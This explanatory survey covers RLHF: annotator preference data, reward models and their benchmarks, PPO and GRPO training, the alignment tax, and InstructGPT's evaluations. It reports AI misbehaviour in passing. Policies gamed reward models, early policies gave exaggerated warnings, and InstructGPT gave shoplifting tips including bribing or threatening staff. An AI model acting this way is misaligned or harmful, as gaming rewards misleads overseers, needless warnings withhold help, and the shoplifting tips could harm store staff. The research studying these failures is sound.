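Good agreement within a small, mostly English-speaking group of annotators is weak evidence of what anyone else would prefer. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person rank the responses to each prompt, so the data rarely shows where annotators disagreed, and a single score combines their views. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the average preference may be the wrong target for some text. For example, if a response mainly affects a minority group, the judgement of annotators from that group should perhaps count for more.

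The researchers influenced the rankings as well. They wrote the instructions, revised them during the project and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They suspect that InstructGPT's hedging comes partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved.

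The researchers' biggest choice was which aim annotators should prioritise when aims conflicted. Annotators put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model was trained on a different standard from the one used to judge the finished models. The evaluation instructions still allowed annotators to prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or loans. In borderline cases, annotators were to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers had considered training the model to refuse some requests, but they worried that it would also refuse innocuous ones and thought the right threshold would differ between applications.

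Customers determined which situations the rankings covered. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees' contacts. Annotators saw a customer's prompt without knowing where the response would appear or who would read it. A customer's wishes may also differ from those of its users, for example when a company hopes to keep people on its site for as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they consider it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

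Later reward models also favour some people's views. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used reward models to score the possible answers to opinion questions, then compared the scores with how different demographic groups answered. The models tended to favour the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.67 on one set of survey questions. If each model's leanings were independent, every group would have come out about equally well on average.

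### Separating helpfulness from harmlessness

Anthropic and Meta both dealt with the conflict between aims by collecting separate data for each aim. Bai and colleagues had crowd workers talk to a model and choose between two responses at every turn. In one version of the task, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant. They chose workers by the quality of their writing, expecting that people who held interesting conversations would also judge well, and did not filter them by agreement.

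The data came in three batches:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

The later batches contain better responses, which are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model was right on 74 per cent of held-out comparisons from the first batch, 70 per cent from the second and 67 per cent from the third.

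A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and one trained only on red-teaming data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. A model trained on a mixture of the two learned to do both. Bai and colleagues suggest that such a model may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard. Larger models lost less accuracy when the mixture was uneven. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 per cent for one with 52 billion.

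Bai and colleagues also checked whether the gap between two responses' scores predicted people's choices as the Bradley-Terry model implies. With helpfulness data alone, the gap very accurately predicted how often people chose the higher-scored response. With mixed data, the predictions were slightly underconfident. These results applied to responses like those in the training data, and the scores became less reliable for policies whose responses scored much higher.

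The way Anthropic collected the data caused two weaknesses. First, the researchers had not expected crowd workers to check facts, and workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. On a test question about how American presidential elections work, the reward model scored a fluent answer with the wrong number of electors much higher than an honest "I don't know". Second, red-teaming workers were told to choose the worse response, which steered conversations towards harm and left few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Early policies learned to give exaggerated warnings, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues advise others to have workers choose the better response even when the workers are trying to provoke a bad one.

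Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta preferred pairs to longer rankings because they let it cover more prompts, and it collected over 1.4 million comparisons. For the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, and Meta removed every comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

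To use the strength of each preference, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score gap in the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin was larger when the annotator saw a clearer difference between two responses, which pushed the reward model to score them further apart. This improved the helpfulness model somewhat, but Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that the gains shrank at larger scale.

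On Meta's test comparisons for helpfulness, the helpfulness model was right 63.2 per cent of the time and the safety model 56.2 per cent. On the safety comparisons, the safety model scored 64.5 per cent and the helpfulness model 62.8. Anthropic's single-purpose models had fallen below chance on each other's data, but Meta's did not, probably because Meta mixed some of each kind of data into both training sets. The helpfulness model was right on 80.7 per cent of helpfulness comparisons where annotators saw a significant difference between the responses, but on only 54.7 per cent where they saw almost none. Mistakes matter less when the responses are that close, since people hardly care which one is chosen.

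During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if it had marked the prompt as risky or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta therefore set the priority between safety and helpfulness with a written rule, whereas Anthropic's single model had to learn it from the comparisons. Meta could change its rule without collecting new data, but it had to train and run two reward models.

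Meta also started both reward models from versions of the chat model, because a reward model that has less knowledge than the policy might reward false statements it cannot detect. Meta gathered new comparisons of its latest models' responses each week, because a reward model's accuracy can quickly decline as the policy's responses change.

### Testing reward models

A simple test of a reward model is whether it gives the better of two responses a higher score. *RewardBench* (2024) collected prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Reward models soon did well on it, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher scores on the benchmark tended to produce worse policies.

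Malik and colleagues built a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. Most of the test pairs each prompt with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. About 70 per cent of the prompts came from people's real conversations with chatbots and were previously unpublished, so models were less likely to have trained on them. The six parts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions such as answering without the letter u, and questions with several equally good answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should score every correct colour above a wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green.

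Reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original *RewardBench*. The best in mid-2025, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1 per cent but scored only 66.3 per cent on precise instructions. It scored higher overall than much larger general models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 per cent.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted anything useful. They had a language model write 16 responses to each of many prompts and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Here they could use the benchmark to identify poor reward models but not the best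 ones. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to around 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, mainly because the reward model and the policy had been built from different models. A reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct did badly at training a Tülu 3 policy, although both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

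*R-Align* (2026) found the same gap between a reward model's test scores and the results of training with it. It compared two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a verdict. The two scored similarly on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily when either was used to train a policy. However, one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed. *R-Align* proposes checking a reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts, since a model can pick the right response for bad reasons.

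*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) traces part of the problem to how benchmarks count mistakes. Ordinary accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad, but some do no harm to reinforcement learning and a few help it. For example, misranking two responses that the policy would almost never write can have little effect. Weighting errors by the harm they do usually made the scores correlate better with the policies' final performance, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

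Newer benchmarks also test reward models on more specialised work, including long texts (*Long-form RewardBench*, 2026) and research reports (*DeepResearch RewardBench*, 2026). *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, which a single averaged score cannot do. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlations for two earlier personalised tests were 0.03 and 0.14.

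Some developers now combine several kinds of judgement in one reward. The system in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds together an overall score, scores on a list of criteria specific to the prompt, and the results of programs that check exact constraints. It ranked first overall on *RewardBench 2* among the systems compared, without changing the language model that does the judging. Programs can count words or detect a forbidden letter without error, and reward models trained on comparisons had been weakest at checking such constraints.

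## Optimising the model against the reward with PPO

A reward model can score any response, so training no longer needs a person to write or rank answers to each prompt. In the last step of training InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The policy, which starts as a copy of a fine-tuned model, answers these prompts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2017, then adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher.

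The reward model scores a response sampled from the policy. Because text doesn't change smoothly with the policy's parameters, ordinary gradient training can't optimise the reward directly. PPO instead adjusts the token probabilities, which do change smoothly. It makes tokens more probable when the outcome is better than expected and less probable when it is worse.

### One training step

Ouyang and colleagues use 512 prompts in each round. The policy generates one response to each prompt, up to about 1,000 tokens long. The reward model gives the finished response a single score. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, then calculates the probability it assigns to each token of the response.

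The training program combines these results into a reward for every token $y_t$:

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})} + \begin{cases} r_\theta(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

The first term, the KL penalty, subtracts a little reward if the policy $\pi_\phi$ makes the token more probable than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and adds a little if the policy makes it less probable. The reward model's score $r_\theta$ is added only at the end of the response.

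Scores aren't comparable between prompts, and a single score doesn't show which tokens helped. PPO therefore uses a value model, which predicts at each point in the response how much reward is still to come. If $V_t$ is the prediction before token $t$, and $V_{t+1}$ the prediction after it, the surprise at that token is

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Suppose the value model predicts 0.8 before a token and 1.1 after it, and the KL penalty on the token is 0.01. The surprise is then 0.29, which suggests that the token improved the response. The advantage $A_t$, the number that PPO uses for its update, adds up this surprise and later ones with shrinking weights:

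$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the reward that followed minus the reward the value model predicted. This estimate is accurate on average but noisy. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is much steadier but depends on the value model being accurate at the next token. Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common choice. The value model trains alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

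The simplest update would move the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_1 \cdots y_{t-1})$$

If every advantage were 1, this update would be supervised fine-tuning on the model's own response. But advantages vary in size and can be negative. A negative advantage lowers a token's probability, so the policy also learns from examples of what to avoid, which demonstrations don't provide.

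PPO adds a limit on how far one batch of responses can move the policy. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated it, and calls the ratio $\rho_t$. It then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it, and its advantage is positive. Training can raise the probability to 0.12, but beyond that the objective is flat and the token has no further effect. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. The minimum matters when other updates have moved a probability the wrong way. If a good token has dropped to 0.05, the objective is not flat there and the full correction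 still applies.

OpenAI split each round's responses into eight groups of 64, made one update per group, and then discarded the responses and generated new ones. Every ratio in the first group is 1, so clipping can take effect only after earlier updates have changed the policy. The run used 256,000 responses, which works out to 500 rounds, 4,000 updates and about eight responses per prompt. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this constant need for new responses as a trade-off for PPO's stability.

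### Four models at once

Each step involves four models. For the largest InstructGPT model, they were:

| Model | Parameters | Training | Work for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion | Updated | Writes it token by token, then learns from it |
| Reference model | 175 billion | Frozen | Reads it once |
| Reward model | 6 billion | Frozen | Reads it once |
| Value model | 6 billion | Updated | Reads it, then learns from it |

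OpenAI stored weights as 16-bit numbers, so the policy and the reference model each take up about 350 gigabytes. The two models in training need much more memory because each also has a 32-bit copy of its weights, a gradient for every parameter, and two running averages per parameter that the optimiser uses to set the size of each change. The frozen models need none of this. Generation is the slow part, because the policy has to run once for every token it writes, whereas the other models can process a finished response in one pass.

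Smaller teams have found ways to save memory. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes loading only the fine-tuned model in full and representing the other three as LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a shared model. Teams can also keep the frozen models in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics processors.

### The full objective

Over the whole run, InstructGPT's training maximises

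$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The first average is over customer prompts and the policy's responses to them. It contains the reward score and the KL penalty, now summed over the whole response, with $\beta = 0.02$. The second average is over documents from GPT-3's pretraining data. It is the ordinary next-token objective, with weight $\gamma = 27.8$.

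The penalty can change which response training favours. Suppose the policy writes two responses to the same prompt. The first gets a reward score of 1.5, and the logarithm of its probability ratio is 20, so the penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which leaves 1.1. The second scores only 1.3, but its log-ratio is 5, so the penalty is 0.1, which leaves 1.2. If the value model had predicted 1.15, training would make the second response more probable and the first less probable, even though the reward model scored the first higher.

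A log-ratio of 20 means that the policy makes the response about 485 million times as probable as the reference model does. In a 100-token response, this requires each token to be only about 22 per cent more probable on average, because the per-token ratios multiply.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves within one round, but the policy could still drift a long way over 500 rounds. The KL penalty limits this drift because it always measures the policy's distance from the same starting point. Without the penalty, the policy can more easily learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. When Ouyang and colleagues varied $\beta$, people rated the resulting models highest at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly at both 0 and 2.

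### The alignment tax

The first PPO models had no pretraining term, and they got worse at several standard language tests. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
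| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Adding pretraining data recovered most of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the DROP score hardly recovered. Even without this data, PPO raised the score from 56 to 70 per cent on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another.

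Reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the loss on DROP, since the SFT model, trained only on demonstrations, had already dropped to 15.8, though this model is not the exact starting point of the PPO runs. With solved examples in the prompt, the same SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it could evidently still do the task. DROP scores answers by their overlap with a short target, and the demonstrations may mostly have changed how the model phrased an answer when nothing in the prompt showed the expected form. Plain PPO scored only 27.8 even with examples, which looks more like a real loss of ability. Mixing in pretraining data raised that score to 33.3 and returned SQuADv2 with examples to GPT-3's level.

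Ouyang and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty, without the pretraining term, never fully restored their 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and the reward fell sharply. A stronger penalty holds the policy closer to a model that still has the abilities. They made GPT-3 itself the reference model and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value.

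The researchers concluded that the pretraining data was critical. This is plausible because the KL penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts and the responses the policy writes. A larger $\beta$ makes the policy more like GPT-3 on that text, which gives up the gains from training, but it doesn't directly constrain the policy on other kinds of text. An update that helps the model write a poem for a customer can still make it worse at answering numerical questions about a passage. The pretraining term covers a huge range of documents, so it penalises such damage directly.

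OpenAI mixed in eight pretraining examples for each PPO response, about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With only four per response, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. In preliminary experiments, using 32 improved human ratings but took several times as long. Even with this mix, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below when OpenAI trained it for twice as many episodes.

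### What the training cost

Training the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO with the pretraining mix. A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in one day at a million billion calculations per second. GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640, so the PPO run used about 1.6 per cent as much computation. These figures exclude the annotators' work and the experiments needed to find good settings. For modern post-training, Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs.

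Reinforcement learning runs have since become much longer. After releasing the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors. Supervised fine-tuning can also be a large job. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe that used 64 eight-processor machines for supervised fine-tuning and 8 to 32 for its reinforcement learning stages.

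### Why PPO is hard to run

Supervised fine-tuning trains one model on a fixed dataset. In PPO, the policy generates the training data and is updated using the value model's estimates, and the value model has to be updated as the policy changes. A small mistake in one place can therefore ruin the run without causing an obvious error. OpenAI's own runs without the pretraining mix all diverged when the learning rate was above about 0.000008.

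Researchers outside OpenAI had trouble reproducing the results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) called stable training a puzzle. It tested the parts of PPO and found that the key factor was constraining how far the policy moves.

In the most detailed replication, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts, because summaries are short and bad ones are fairly easy to recognise. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate throughout. Larger models produced better summaries, as in the original work, and the two larger ones beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5 rather than a person judged the summaries, so the results are better evidence that the pipeline worked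 than of exactly how good the summaries were.

The replication lists more than 20 details that affect the outcome, and some are easy to get wrong:

- **Dropout.** This common technique switches off random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token different probabilities on two passes. PPO's ratio then doesn't start at 1, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable, so dropout has to be off.
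- **The end token.** Programs fill short sequences with padding so that all the sequences in a batch have equal length, and many use the end-of-text token for this. Training ignores padding, so it then ignores the real end token as well, and the model never learns to stop.
- **Where to read the score.** The reward model produces a number at every token, but only the one at the end token is meaningful. In one example, the number was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end. The numbers before the end were almost always negative.

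The last point causes trouble when a response reaches the length limit before it finishes. The reward model wasn't trained on such fragments, so its scores for them are unpredictable. Lambert recommends scoring only responses that finish and giving the rest a fixed penalty.

OpenAI initialised the value model from the reward model, which already estimates how good a response is. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a widely used type of open-source training software, does the same, and also keeps the policy fixed at the start of training so that the value model can catch up. It is also common to rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports that this gave much better results and kept training stable for a long time, although the model still gradually deteriorated late in training.

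### Removing the value model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids the value model's problems by doing without one. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for training on mathematics, and it became very popular in 2025 and 2026 as developers trained models to reason. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the average score of the group replaces the value model's prediction:

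$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If four responses have reward scores of 1.5, 0.7, 0.9 and −0.6, their mean is 0.625 and their standard deviation, which measures their spread, is 0.77. The advantages are 1.14, 0.10, 0.36 and −1.60, so training mainly favours the first response and discourages the last. The method is otherwise close to PPO. It keeps the clipped ratio but usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the reward.

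Without a value model, GRPO needs less memory and computation for training. The saving would have been small for OpenAI's largest policy, whose value model was only a thirtieth of its size, but it is large when the value model is another copy of the policy. But GRPO requires the policy to generate many responses to each prompt. It also normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it can't single out the step where a long answer went wrong.

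Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem. If four responses score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update is about as strong as in the previous example, although the differences may be only noise in the reward model. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but Lambert points out that this reduces the weight of hard problems where only one or two attempts succeeded, which may be the most useful to learn from. If every response in a group gets the same score, neither version learns anything from the prompt. Another variant, DAPO, therefore filters out prompts where all the answers are right or all are wrong.

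GSPO changes the clipping by computing one ratio for the whole response, because the ratio for a single token can be numerically unstable in very large models. VAPO brings back the value model and gives it extra pretraining, and its reported results are better than GRPO's.

Many of these differences matter less in practice than the formulas suggest. Developers often make only one update per batch, in which case the ratio stays at 1, clipping never takes effect, and the KL penalty is the main restraint on the policy. Tülu 3, for example, used four passes over each batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one for the model with 405 billion, to keep training stable. Many developers also remove the KL penalty when a program checks the answers, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem is harder to fake than a response that a reward model scores highly. Preference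 rewards still require more caution, and Chang and colleagues put RLHF last among their training stages to give the policy less time to exploit them.

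## Do people prefer a small trained model to a much larger base model?

PPO raises a policy's scores from a reward model, but the policy can sometimes earn higher scores without writing better answers. OpenAI therefore had annotators compare InstructGPT's answers with those of other models. In the best-known result, the annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

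### How OpenAI compared the models

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They compared five kinds of model, each at three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). These were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt placed before the customer's request, the SFT model, the PPO model, and InstructGPT, their name for the PPO model trained with pretraining data.

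Two of the researchers held a competition to find a good few-shot prompt for GPT-3. Each spent an hour using the model and submitted their two best prompts. The winner was the prompt that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

The researchers measured how often annotators preferred each model's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the range. Comparing every pair among the fifteen models would have taken 105 sets of comparisons.

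The claim about the 1.3-billion-parameter model is based on its results against this common opponent, the SFT model. The small model won more often than the full-sized GPT-3 did, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says that annotators preferred the small model's outputs, which sounds like a direct comparison. But the only direct comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues report for customers' prompts are between 175-billion-parameter models.

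Beating a common opponent more often doesn't guarantee winning a direct match, because preferences can be circular. Two other results help to show how reliable the inference is. The largest InstructGPT model won 73.4 per cent of its comparisons with the SFT model, while a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN data won 29.8 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of InstructGPT beating the FLAN version should be

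$$\frac{0.734/0.266}{0.298/0.702} \approx 6.5$$

or a win rate of 87 per cent. In direct matches it won 78 per cent. The same calculation for a version fine-tuned on the T0 data predicts 88 per cent, and the actual figure was 79. Both times the common opponent identified the right winner but exaggerated the margin. The small InstructGPT model would therefore probably beat GPT-3 in a direct match, but by how much is unclear.

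### Results between models of the same size

The direct matches provide firmer evidence about the training itself, because both models have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining. These are the win rates of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model:

| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt | 71% (±4) |
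| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (±4) |

The few-shot prompt cut the trained model's win rate against GPT-3 from 85 to 71 per cent. This reduced the gap in Bradley-Terry scores from 1.73 to 0.90, so a prompt that took a few hours to find removed about half of the trained model's advantage.

The FLAN and T0 versions did no better than GPT-3 with this prompt, although each had trained on about a million examples. They also did worse than the SFT model, which had trained on about 13,000 prompts. This is probably because their data contained little open-ended writing.

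Among the models OpenAI trained on its own data, annotators preferred the PPO models to the SFT models. Mixing pretraining data into PPO training, which OpenAI did to limit the alignment tax, made little difference to their preferences.

OpenAI annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the result does not depend on the models having learned particular annotators' tastes.

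The annotators also marked specific faults. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task, kept to explicit limits such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and used language suitable for a customer assistant. On closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, an answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made something up in 21 per cent of these answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The researchers combined the results across model sizes because they had too little data to compare sizes reliably, so these results don't show whether the smallest InstructGPT model made things up less often than the largest GPT-3.

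### What the small model still could not do

On standard tests, the small model remained far behind the full-sized GPT-3. These are scores with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
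| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 56.7 | 69.2 | 74.0 |
| SST (judging whether a text is positive) | 59.2 | 81.2 | 89.8 |

Training helped the small model a lot with pronouns and sentiment, but made it worse at answering questions about a passage and at translation. Even with solved examples in the prompt, it did not outscore the full-sized GPT-3 on any of the six tests.

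Preference ratings and test scores measure different things, so the two results are compatible. A customer who asks for a story gets little from a model that responds with more writing exercises, however capable the model is. Because the training was so small compared with pretraining, OpenAI suggests that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting. People can therefore prefer a small model that reliably attempts the task to a large one that often doesn't. This advantage should shrink on requests that are too hard for the small model.

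Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their training did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. They infer that investing in more of this training was, at the time, better than investing in larger models, but they claim this only for the kinds of language tasks their customers brought.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Annotators often can't tell whether a fluent answer is true, so the researchers tested truthfulness separately with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. Human raters generally found the PPO models' answers somewhat more truthful and informative than GPT-3's. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

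An early version of the paper said that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the version Ouyang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference says only "more often". They thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains. On those scores, the largest InstructGPT model gave truthful and informative answers 69 per cent of the time and GPT-3 25 per cent, whereas human raters found only a small improvement.

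Annotators rated the toxicity of text that three 175-billion-parameter models wrote to continue 1,729 prompts, many of them likely to draw out offensive text. When both were instructed to be polite, respectful and unbiased, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the two were about equally toxic.

When the instruction asked for maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, averaging 0.40 on an automatic toxicity scale compared with 0.29. The training had mostly made the model more obedient, so whether it reduced toxicity depended on the instruction. The SFT model was the least toxic of the three, but annotators liked its outputs least, possibly because they were very short or broken.

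The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A model scores 1 if it rates both sentences equally likely and 0 if it is certain of one. The largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models had almost identical scores, at 0.74 on one set of pairs and 0.41 on the other. With the instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on both sets (0.70 against 0.80, and 0.24 against 0.36), which counts as more bias. This measure treats any strong leaning towards one sentence as bias, whether or not it follows a stereotype, and the instruction seems to have made InstructGPT more certain in general.

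Sexual or violent content, abuse and insults to protected groups were rare in responses to customers' prompts. OpenAI found no significant difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3 on these.

Following instructions better can also make a model more dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues asked both models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes, hiding goods in clothing, and bribing or threatening an employee. The researchers regard this tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps their models' greatest limitation. It's a predictable result of telling annotators to prioritise helpfulness in the training data.

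### Other tests of training against size

Stiennon and colleagues had earlier compared the effects of training and size on a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. They measured how often annotators preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61 per cent of the time, while a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, won 43 per cent of the time.

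This comparison is also indirect, because each model was judged against the same baseline. But the larger model had been trained on the task, so it was harder to beat than a base model, and its worse result can't be explained by a failure to attempt a summary. Size still mattered, since a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback clearly beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

Part of the feedback model's advantage came from writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the imitation model. Annotators still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time after the results were adjusted for length.

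The models also differ in how much human work went into them. Annotators spent thousands of hours giving feedback, and the researchers were unable to collect an equivalent amount of new demonstrations for the imitation model. The result shows that a smaller model with more human input can beat a larger one with less, but it does not show that collecting comparisons is the best use of annotators' time.

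Bai and colleagues tested dialogue by having crowd workers chat with two models at once. The researchers turned the workers' choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, where the probability that a model with a lead of $\Delta$ points wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64 per cent. The main opponent was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to respond as if it were always given a prompt full of example conversations, so it was closer to a well-prompted base model than to a plain one.

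Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowd workers' ratings rose with size along roughly parallel lines for the models trained on human feedback and the ones that only imitated the prompt. Feedback training therefore added about the same number of points at every size, so the gain can be expressed as an increase in size. If a tenfold increase in parameters adds $b$ points and feedback training adds $c$ points, the training has the same effect as multiplying the size by $10^{c/b}$. With made-up values of $b = 100$ and $c = 200$, for example, it would be equivalent to a hundredfold increase. Bai and colleagues describe the real gains in effective size as large.

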